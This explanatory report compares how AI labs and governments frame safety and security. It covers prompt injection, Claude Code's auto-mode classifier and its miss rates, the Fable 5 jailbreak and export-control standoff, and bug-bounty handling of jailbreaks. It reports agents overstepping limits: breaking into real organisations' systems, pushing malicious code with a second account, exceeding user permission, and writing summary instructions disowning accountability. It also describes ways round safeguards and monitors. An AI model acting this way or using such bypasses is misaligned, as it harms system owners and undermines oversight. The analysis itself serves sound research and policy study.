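Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each set out the dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and the protections it will add if it finds them. In the versions used during 2025, "security" mainly meant protecting a model's weights from theft. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a "security standard" to make the weights harder to steal and a separate "deployment standard", which included its jailbreak classifiers, to stop the model from helping with weapons of mass destruction. Google DeepMind likewise distinguished "security mitigations" from "deployment mitigations", and OpenAI kept its "security controls" separate from its safeguards against malicious users.

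This division follows the direction test. Prompt injection fits neither half well, and it isn't the kind of catastrophe the frameworks address. Companies instead discuss it in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 covered it in a chapter on "agentic safety", although it is a security problem under the rule test.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
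|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Deployment safeguards; success rates from its own tests | Safeguards against misuse; a capability threshold | Deployment mitigations; a capability threshold |
| Prompt injection | System cards; success rates for several tests | System card; one score for GPT-5.5 | No score in the documents for Gemini 3 |
| Theft of weights | Security standard; a capability threshold | Security controls; a capability threshold | Security mitigations; a capability threshold |
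| Containment of agents | Engineering posts; miss rates for one classifier | "Security" in August 2026, "Safety" in November; a target time for alerts | Monitoring, as a protection against misalignment |

None of these entries is a guarantee. The thresholds are also easy to misread, because they describe how dangerous a model has to be before the company adds a protection. OpenAI, for instance, counts a model as "critical" in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. A threshold in a nuclear plant would instead limit how often a protection may fail.

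OpenAI's use of "security" widened in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the security measures OpenAI introduced while developing its model Astra. They include encrypting the weights to keep outsiders from taking the model, and restricting the model's network access to contain it. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI then described its safeguards as resting on monitoring, alignment and security, and defined security as measures that limit what AI systems can access or affect.

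Under the direction test, limiting what a model can affect is safety work. But OpenAI's new use of "security" for this work is defensible, because a network block works the same way against a thief, a confused model or a misaligned one. OpenAI seems to use the word for protections that don't depend on the model behaving well.

OpenAI didn't keep to this usage for long. On 18 November 2026 it published *Managing frontier AI risk* under the heading "Safety". The first protection in the document is containing models in sandboxes, followed by alignment tests, monitoring and safeguards against misuse, all in one scheme. Journalists have also used both terms for the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) treats it as a set of safety rules in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, whereas The Free Press Journal calls it OpenAI's "core security document" in *OpenAI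 To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*.

Headings are weak evidence of confused thinking, since a web editor may have picked them. A bigger problem is that a reader may take "security" to mean prevention. OpenAI's new monitoring system is a serious investment, adding about 20% in computing overhead by Constantin's estimate. But it is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and an agent can do a great deal in that time.

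Some cases would be hard to classify under any scheme. Willison describes one from OpenAI's September 2026 reports on misaligned models. When an agent's conversation nears its length limit, the agent writes a summary and continues from that. One model in training added instructions to its summary telling itself that it did not answer to corporations or governments. Willison files the case under prompt injection, though no outsider was involved. OpenAI observed this behaviour very rarely, in a training run that did not produce the final Astra model, and saw no change in how the model acted afterwards.

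### The renamed institutes

Two governments have also changed their labels. When the UK's AISI changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025, its remit narrowed to exclude bias and freedom of speech, and it gained a criminal misuse team shared with the Home Office.

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that includes neither "safety" nor "security". The center is still responsible for testing models for "demonstrable" risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. The department also assigned it to look for back doors in foreign AI systems and to resist foreign regulation that the department considers burdensome. Both governments narrowed their institutes' scope to dangers related to national security, but kept the misuse testing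 that had been the core of the institutes' technical work.

The British institute, AISI, still encounters problems that involve no criminal. According to Willison's summary of its report, AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts during an evaluation in late July 2026. In the worst case, an agent pursuing a test exercise tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used a second account to vouch for the code. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Willison was surprised that the institute tested them in that state without a network sandbox. As far as AISI knows, the attempts failed and did no real harm.

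### Did companies remove hard boundaries?

In his Zenity Labs essay, Bargury gives three examples of limits that companies gave up. Anthropic had been reluctant to let Claude browse the web, Microsoft had removed links generated by Copilot, and OpenAI had kept its browsing agent, Operator, in a separate experimental interface. "These hard boundaries are all gone by now," he writes, and he blames market pressure.

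The companies' announcements confirm two of the three changes. Anthropic gave Claude web search in March 2025, presenting it as a way to get more current answers. OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025 as a research preview on its own site, moved its abilities into ChatGPT that July and closed the site soon afterwards. OpenAI gave a product reason, saying it combined Operator with its research tool because many of the tasks people gave Operator suited that tool better.

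Bargury infers that each company gave up a protection to keep up with competitors, but neither said so. He cites no release notes or internal documents for any of the three examples, so his own account is the only evidence he gives for the Microsoft one. His inference is reasonable because companies add features that customers want, but demand for a feature doesn't show that a company neglected the risk when adding it.

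It's also unclear whether all three were hard boundaries. Without web access, Claude couldn't fetch a hostile page, regardless of the model's output. But Operator could read hostile pages and act on them from launch. At most, its separate site kept the browser apart from whatever else the user had connected to ChatGPT.

Anthropic then replaced its total ban with a narrower hard boundary and later tightened it, which doesn't fit the story of companies removing limits one by one. As Willison explains, it built Claude's page-fetching tool to visit only addresses that the user had typed or that the companion search tool had returned. Ordinary software enforced this, so that an injected instruction couldn't make Claude put private data into an address and visit it. Ayush Paul found a gap in the boundary, an exception for links on pages Claude had already fetched, which has since been closed.

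Claude Code also has a sandbox that lets it read files but write only inside its workspace, and that blocks the network by default. Zuplo's *Anthropic Just Made the Case for MCP Gateways* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that this reduced permission prompts by 84%. Zuplo sells network controls for agents, so it has a commercial interest in this result. Still, the sandbox is a good example of how hard boundaries can make an agent more convenient to use, because an agent that can't do much damage doesn't need to ask permission as often.

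### Auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode is the clearest case of a soft boundary taking over. By default, the agent used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests. A sandbox makes many of them unnecessary but needs configuring for each new ability. Users could also turn off every check with a setting whose name includes the word "dangerously". Anthropic offered auto mode as a middle option, in which a classifier approves or denies actions in the user's place.

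Ordinary software first sorts the agent's actions. It lets the agent read and search files, and edit files within the project, since the user can review and undo those edits later. It sends shell commands, web requests and most other actions to the classifier, a Claude model. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reasons at more length before deciding.

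Anthropic deliberately removes the agent's explanations from this classifier's input, so that the agent can't use them to sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also removes the contents of web pages and files, so that an injected instruction can't reach the classifier directly. If a file instructs the agent to send passwords to a stranger, the classifier can detect the problem without seeing the file, because the user never asked for passwords to be sent anywhere. A separate check scans incoming text for injections and warns the agent about them.

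Parts of this resemble Anderson's reference monitor, since the software keeps tool results out of the classifier's input. But the classifier isn't consulted on every action, and it is a language model, which nobody can verify completely, so its decisions still can't be guaranteed.

Anthropic published the error rates for each stage:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 actions by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
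| Dangerous actions allowed, in 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks allowed, in 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also causes the system to let through nearly three times as many dangerous actions. Anthropic is open about this tradeoff and calls the resulting 17% miss rate "the honest number". That figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

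In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

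In August 2026 Anthropic nevertheless made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why. By then users were approving 97% of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off. Anthropic also had a research firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and insert one clearly dangerous command into each tester's permission prompts. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode stopped 89% of the same commands.

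People did worse the longer they worked, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode's classifier alone, so a check by people this inattentive would have added almost nothing.

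The comparison probably understates how well human reviewers do in general. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code or customers of their own to lose. An engineer working on a live database may read more carefully. In March, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Users can switch back, but a default mostly affects people who never think about it, and some of them used to read the prompts.

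Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different kinds of work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with attacks designed to beat it. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The clean result on 720 prompt injections is weak evidence about auto mode itself, since the same Claude models let through only 0.09% of attacks with the checks off.

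*Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested auto mode on tasks where it was unclear how far the user's permission extended. It found that auto mode missed far more unauthorized actions than Anthropic had reported, in large part because file edits inside the project never reach the classifier. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the miss rate isn't an estimate for ordinary work, but the test did show that actions can bypass the check through these edits.

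According to Willison, Rehberger reported in August 2026 that he could get Claude Code to run hostile code in auto mode in about 80% of attempts. Rehberger also reported that in a few runs, the classifier then blocked Claude's efforts to stop the code. A reader pointed out to Willison that the model hadn't obeyed any planted instruction, so this wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense. That helps explain how auto mode could do so badly in this test and so well in the other.

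According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier. On this view, the real boundary is isolation by the operating system together with limits on network traffic. Crosley considers this view correct, and as engineering it is. But it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's announcement of the default, which presents auto mode as safer than human approval. The announcement also includes "hard denies", which are actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending a user's secrets outside. Although the rule is absolute, a hard deny is a soft boundary by Bargury's definition, because a model still has to recognise that an action falls under the rule.

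The commercial motive here is partly documented. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. In October 2026 it announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps too, although the safety figures it had published were for Claude Code.

### The normalization of deviance

Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, recommends Rehberger's more general explanation for changes like these. The phrase "normalization of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. An organisation skips a precaution, nothing bad happens, and it skips it again, until people no longer see this as a departure from the rules. Shuttles had come back with damage to the kind of seal that later failed on Challenger, and each safe return made the damage look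 more acceptable. Rehberger thinks companies are doing the same with AI agents, because prompt injection hasn't yet caused a disaster big enough to frighten anyone.

Challenger was the 25th shuttle flight. By the 3/n rule, 24 flights without a disaster are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 12%, so they were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. AI companies have far more runs to learn from and can estimate their accident rates much better than NASA could. Past runs are less useful for estimating the risk of attack, because a year without a successful attack may only mean that nobody competent has tried, and thieves have more reason to try as agents gain access to more things worth stealing.

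Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes a change that resembles what Vaughan studied. The company writes that a year earlier it would have "rejected out of hand" giving Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. By May 2026 such access was routine. Anthropic says this is because failures have become less likely and because it would now give up more by not using agents.

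An organisation whose standards were slipping would probably explain a relaxed rule in much the same way as one with good reasons for the change. It helps to ask whether the organisation measured the risk first, and whether it ever makes its rules stricter. Anthropic does fairly well on both. It tested auto mode extensively before making it the default, and in April 2026 it decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the damage the model could do. But measuring risk only partly protects against slipping standards, because a 17% failure rate can come to seem normal if a company publishes it often enough.

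OpenAI still seems aware of the risk, though it looks worse at first sight. The Free Press Journal reports that it began rewriting the Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, when a company has most to gain from softer rules. But OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run, kept many Astra projects on hold until they met a tougher security standard, and tightened its safeguards.

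Willison takes the argument seriously and predicted that 2026 would bring a "challenger disaster" for coding agents. After Anthropic's August announcement, he said he would love to be wrong but wanted more independent confirmation.

### When mixing the two is good engineering

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it's too eager to help, it makes an honest mistake, someone has injected instructions, or it has a goal of its own. Only the third involves an attacker, but Anthropic's response to all four is to block the action. This is sensible, and similar to the approach some safety engineers learned from Stuxnet.

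It is harder to use the same tests for safety and security. Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch overeager actions and mistakes, because it had examples of those. The 17% figure is therefore a poor guide to what an adaptive attacker could do, and a single "safety" score for the feature would hide that limitation.

Combining safety and security also lets one kind of protection work where another fails. Zuplo describes an exercise in which Anthropic's own testers tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that told it to send out his cloud credentials. Claude Code complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the legitimate user, training the model to distrust strangers didn't help. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment, such as blocking the outgoing connection, would have worked.

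The opposite happened in tests that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Cybersecurity360's *Claude raggiunge sistemi reali* explains that an outside partner's test environment had internet access by mistake, although the Claude models in it had been told they had none. The models were supposed to break into a fictitious target, but they broke into the systems of three real organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred live records. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it recognised that the target wasn't part of the exercise. Because the expected network limit didn't exist, the model's own judgement was the only protection left in that case.

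## What happened when a government treated a jailbreak as a security breach?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products. Anybody could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure companies. Two days later the US government learned that researchers had got past Fable's safeguards, and by the following night no customer could use either model.

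### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release in April, but selected organisations could use it through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the same users got a later version, Mythos 5, in June.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos share an underlying model. Fable's safeguard classifiers look for hacking, and any request they flag goes to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A member of the public who got a request past both the classifiers and the model's own training could therefore use the abilities that Anthropic reserved for its partners.

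Anthropic tried to compensate by setting the classifiers to block many requests it believed were harmless, so that they would be less likely to miss a dangerous one. It calls this the safety margin, and Fable's was much larger than in any earlier launch. Fable's safeguards on science were also broad. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong answers.

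### From a report to a shutdown

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. Amazon's researchers found that Fable would point out security flaws in software if they reworded a request it had refused. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a White House call on another subject, and officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

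Accounts of 12 June conflict, and all come from people with a side to defend, most of them anonymous. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government phoned at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A source close to Anthropic denied this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

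At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that immediately required it to have a licence to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world. American export law counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realising that the order would take the models offline, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal.

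The Commerce Department had never used this power before, according to an expert cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Others questioned whether it applied, because customers use a model like Fable over the internet and never receive a copy. Export controls are meant to keep foreigners from obtaining something valuable, but Amazon's researchers had got the model to write something Anthropic's policy prohibited, without taking its weights.

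On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organisations on a government list, including more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the order, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

### Access by identity

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. Lutnick's letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), shows that he was willing to let "certain trusted partners" use it while the public still could not use Fable. OpenAI's trusted-access programme also grants access based on who the user is. The White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports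 that OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default.

An identity check can be a hard boundary. Before a request reaches the model, ordinary software checks whether the account is on a list and rejects the request if it isn't. Clever wording doesn't help an attacker, because the check doesn't depend on the wording. If the code is correct, no account outside the list gets an answer from Mythos 5.

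The check can also distinguish the hospital administrator from the thief who sends the same question, using information that a classifier lacks. Anthropic now writes that legitimate and harmful hacking differ in who does the work and under what authorisation. It expects to keep blocking high-risk security tasks in Fable until it has better ways to limit them to "known good actors".

But the guarantee covers accounts, not what people do with them. A thief can use someone else's account, and Tom's Hardware reports that outsiders used information from a data breach to access the restricted Mythos model in April. Anthropic may also regret approving a customer. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) mentions that Anthropic revoked access to Mythos in a case involving a global telecom company. Even an honest partner could run an agent that reads a hidden instruction on a web page, and every request the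 agent then made would come from an approved account.

An identity check also has to test the right fact. Anthropic could check whether an account belonged to a listed organisation, but it had no list of its public users' nationalities. Nationality would also have been a poor guide to intent. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick himself allowed foreign employees of listed organisations to use Mythos 5.

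Lists also exclude many people with good reasons to use the model. Mike Britton of the security company Abnormal AI, quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, thinks access to a model this capable should be limited to vetted organisations. He may be right about the most dangerous abilities, but the administrator of a small hospital, who also has servers to protect, is unlikely to be on the list.

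### What the bypass showed

Anthropic showed Amazon's unpublished report to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who thinks she is the only outside expert to have read it. Anthropic chose her, but she has said it isn't paying her (The Atlantic, quoted in Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

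Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she argues that removing this ability would make the model worse at repairing software. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report when they signed, so the letter is better evidence of how much they value these models than of what Amazon found.

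Kahn (2026) replies in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to find flaws. Anthropic accepts that a repair can sometimes help someone build an attack. In one case Fable also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. This too may have been defensive, since trying to exploit a flaw is one way to test whether it has been fixed. But the list of tasks that Anthropic published after Fable's return includes exploit development among those the company expects to block. By that list, at least one of the outputs seems to have been something that should be blocked, even if it did no harm.

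Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same. The company reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open Chinese model, could all find the flaws described in Amazon's report. All eight models it tested, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but if the results are right, the outputs in the report gave attackers almost nothing new.

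They are weaker evidence about what the bypass could have done. Researchers can easily check a model's answers when the flaws are already known or planted, but success on easy flaws doesn't show how the model would do on hard ones. Someone would need to try the reworded request on code whose flaws only Mythos 5 can find, then count how many Fable reported. Anthropic doesn't mention such a test in its account. Fox Business reported that administration officials believed the workaround gave access to the model's full hacking abilities. A test like this could have confirmed or refuted that.

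### The government's reasons

In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Reuters. That risk is a legal ground for restrictions, but Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* notes that he gave no basis for why they were necessary.

The fullest statement on the record came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. S&P Global (2026) reports that he told a House committee the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said other departments hadn't reviewed the order and didn't have to. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing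 body.

Anonymous officials gave further reasons. One told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security systems. Another said the administration didn't treat other companies' models the same way because they hadn't reached Mythos's level. Semafor, also citing unnamed sources, reported suspicions of Chinese involvement. Fortune (2026) summarized that report as saying a China-linked group may already have used the bypass, while Tom's Hardware wrote that the group may have had access to Mythos itself. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access to Mythos in their talks about the bypass.

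These reasons require different remedies. A better classifier might stop a jailbreak, but it wouldn't strengthen a government network or remove a spy who had a partner's password. The bypass is also a poor explanation for why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users already had fewer safeguards to get past. Concern about who those users were would explain it better.

The government never published the evidence that might settle this. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted soon afterwards that the government had released neither the order nor its reasons, although reporters later saw copies of the letter. On 18 June four members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind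 the order, whether other models had the same ability, and what would end the restriction. An official told Axios that the government had run its own tests. Outsiders can't tell whether those tests found something worse than Amazon did, which would make the order look much more reasonable.

### The new classifier

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and began changing its safeguards. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency judged the early changes inadequate, so Anthropic made more. It eventually trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

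Anthropic admits that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. The company says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Its description of the agency's view is hard to reconcile with the official's account of why the early changes failed.

The 99% figure covers only one known technique, and the fallback to Opus 4.8 raises a bigger doubt. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the flaws described in Amazon's report and write the same demonstration. Blocking an attacker who had that code would therefore hinder him very little, while a programmer with an innocent bug would get help from a weaker model than the one she chose.

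The new classifier is justified only if the reworded request could also have drawn out abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks. The government seems to have believed it could and Anthropic denied it, so the classifier makes much more sense on the government's view than on Anthropic's. Moussouris had predicted that any attempted fix would weaken the model for defenders, and the extra false alarms suggest she was right.

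### If every jailbreak counts, or none does

Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt all new releases by leading developers. That is probably true, since AISI had found even universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. When Fable returned, Anthropic repeated that it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks.

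Treating every jailbreak as a breach would also penalise developers for being cautious. Amazon's finding counted as a jailbreak only because Fable had refused the original request. If Anthropic had allowed Fable to review code for flaws, there would have been no refusal to bypass. The wider a developer's safety margin, the more refusals there are to get around, and a model with no restrictions can't be jailbroken.

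The official who set Mythos apart from other models suggested a more workable rule, under which a jailbreak matters if it unlocks an ability above a stated level. The government would then have to show that the bypass unlocked such an ability, and it has published no evidence of this. It also didn't insist on perfection, since it eventually let Fable return with a classifier that sometimes misses even the reported technique.

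If no jailbreak counts as a breach, it is hard to say what Anthropic had promised. In its launch post, Anthropic said it had hoped to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone once its safeguards could "reliably prevent misuse", and that the safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release". According to VKTR, it also said at launch that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible, although testers hadn't found one in more than 1,000 hours. In its June statement, Anthropic promised less than "reliably prevent", and a customer who remembered only that phrase could fairly feel misled. The company said it aimed to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to detect and stop successful attacks quickly. It had begun keeping customers' data for 30 days partly for this purpose.

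That is a modest promise, but Anthropic would have broken it if an ordinary criminal could get Mythos-level hacking help from Fable with little effort or money. Nothing published about Amazon's report shows that this was possible.

The weakness of Anthropic's position is that the company decides where its safety margin ends and whether a weaker model could have done the same, and it has an obvious interest in concluding that each bypass is minor. The comparison also becomes more permissive as weaker models improve, so an ability that Anthropic restricts this year may count as ordinary next year because a competitor has released it.

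Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak. A developer that promises only to make this slow and costly needs to settle beforehand who will judge how serious a jailbreak is, how quickly the developer must respond, and when it must withdraw the model. In June there was no agreed procedure for any of this. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and it wants a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process. Kessler expects more rules on releasing such models, but he told the House committee he doesn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". He added that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's spread.

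## Do labs treat a reported jailbreak or injection as a vulnerability?

Makers of ordinary software have long had a standard procedure for judging how serious a reported flaw is, fixing it and telling the public. AI companies now apply nearly the same procedure to prompt injections that harm customers, but not to most jailbreaks.

### How software makers handle a flaw

Log4Shell, made public in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a library that many Java programs use for logging. If an attacker sent a server specially written text, the library could treat part of it as an instruction to fetch outside code, which the server then ran. The flaw is listed in a public catalogue as CVE-2021-44228 (Beraud, 2024). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology scored it 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

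An administrator could look up the flaw's identifier, see which versions of Log4j were affected and check her own servers. Jones reported in *Log4Shell* that upgrading to version 2.15.0 was the best remedy and that federal agencies had until 24 December to protect their systems. That version turned out not to block every attack, so the maintainers soon released others, but anyone could check whether a server had the latest one.

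The person who finds a flaw normally tells the maker privately and waits before publishing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a traditional embargo of a few months, during which the finder may still warn other affected companies. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has taken reports, arranged fixes among several makers and published advisories afterwards. Anthropic follows a similar procedure when Claude finds flaws in other people's software, telling the maintainers first and giving them time to release a fix before the details become public (Anthropic progress page, 2026).

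### When the failure is a matter of chance

An engineer can confirm a reported database flaw by following the steps in the report. The same jailbreak or prompt injection may work against a model on one try and fail on the next, so a useful report has to include how often it works. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which pays outsiders for reports, requires a prompt injection to work at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026).

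A few tries can't establish that an attack works at least half the time. An attack with a true success rate of 40% will succeed in at least five of ten tries about 37% of the time, but in at least 50 of 100 tries only about 3% of the time.

A high threshold makes sense for the staff who have to reproduce each report, but it's a poor measure of danger. If an injection works one time in 20 and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends one victim 20 emails has a 64% chance of success, even though the injection's 5% success rate is far below OpenAI's threshold.

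The idea of repair fits jailbreaks even less well. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, a loophole that somebody has to fix, from an abuse risk, which is often inherent in a useful feature and needs protections against exploitation at scale. OpenAI similarly said when it launched its first bug bounty in 2023 that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because they aren't individual bugs, as quoted by The Verge Today. Whether developers can block jailbreaks as a class is still disputed, but a company can't stop even one specific attack if nobody reports it.

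A public identifier is less useful to customers of a hosted model, since the developer changes the model for everyone and customers have nothing to install. It could still help other developers, because some jailbreaks work on several companies' models. It could also help people who run downloaded copies of open models, which the developer can't update.

Publishing a repaired flaw in Log4j mostly endangers people who haven't updated, but publishing a blocked jailbreak may give others a pattern that they can vary or that still works on a rival's model. That is a good reason to withhold the exact prompt, but a much weaker reason to conceal that the jailbreak existed.

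The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sets out which failures deserve the full disclosure procedure. It counts a failure as a security vulnerability if it is reproducible, widely agreed to be undesirable, likely to give malicious people meaningful help in the near term, and open to a specific, feasible fix. The policy includes universal jailbreaks and the most serious weaknesses involving hacking or biology, but classes most other problems with safeguards as behavioural flaws. The condition about a fix is hard to apply to jailbreaks, because companies that exclude them often do so because they say no such fix exists.

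### What the companies accept

Google launched a separate reward programme for AI flaws in 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems are outside the programme's scope. But OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two injections that qualify. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker.

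These accounts are compatible if Google bases its rewards on the harm an injection causes, not on the technique. Reporting an injection that only changes the wording of a reply earns nothing, but reporting one that alters a victim's account or data in a major product can earn $20,000 before any bonus.

Google excludes jailbreaks from its reward programme because it considers the programme the wrong format for problems with content. It wants the programme to collect reports of security vulnerabilities and abuse issues, and asks people to report content through the product itself, where the report can include the model and the context. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, the thumbs-down button offered labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" but no acknowledgement and no way to track the report. A separate form for unlawful content carried a warning that submitting it did not guarantee action.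 Neither had a place to explain a method that works on many requests, which is the information an engineer would most need.

Google's experience shows that many AI flaws can be handled through the ordinary procedure for vulnerabilities. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* says the company received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year. About one in six led a product team to act, a rate similar to that for its other software. That rate covers reports of every kind, so it is weak evidence of how often a jailbreak report would lead to a fix. The sums are still small; TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* reports that the dedicated AI programme has paid out $350,000, about 2% of that year's total.

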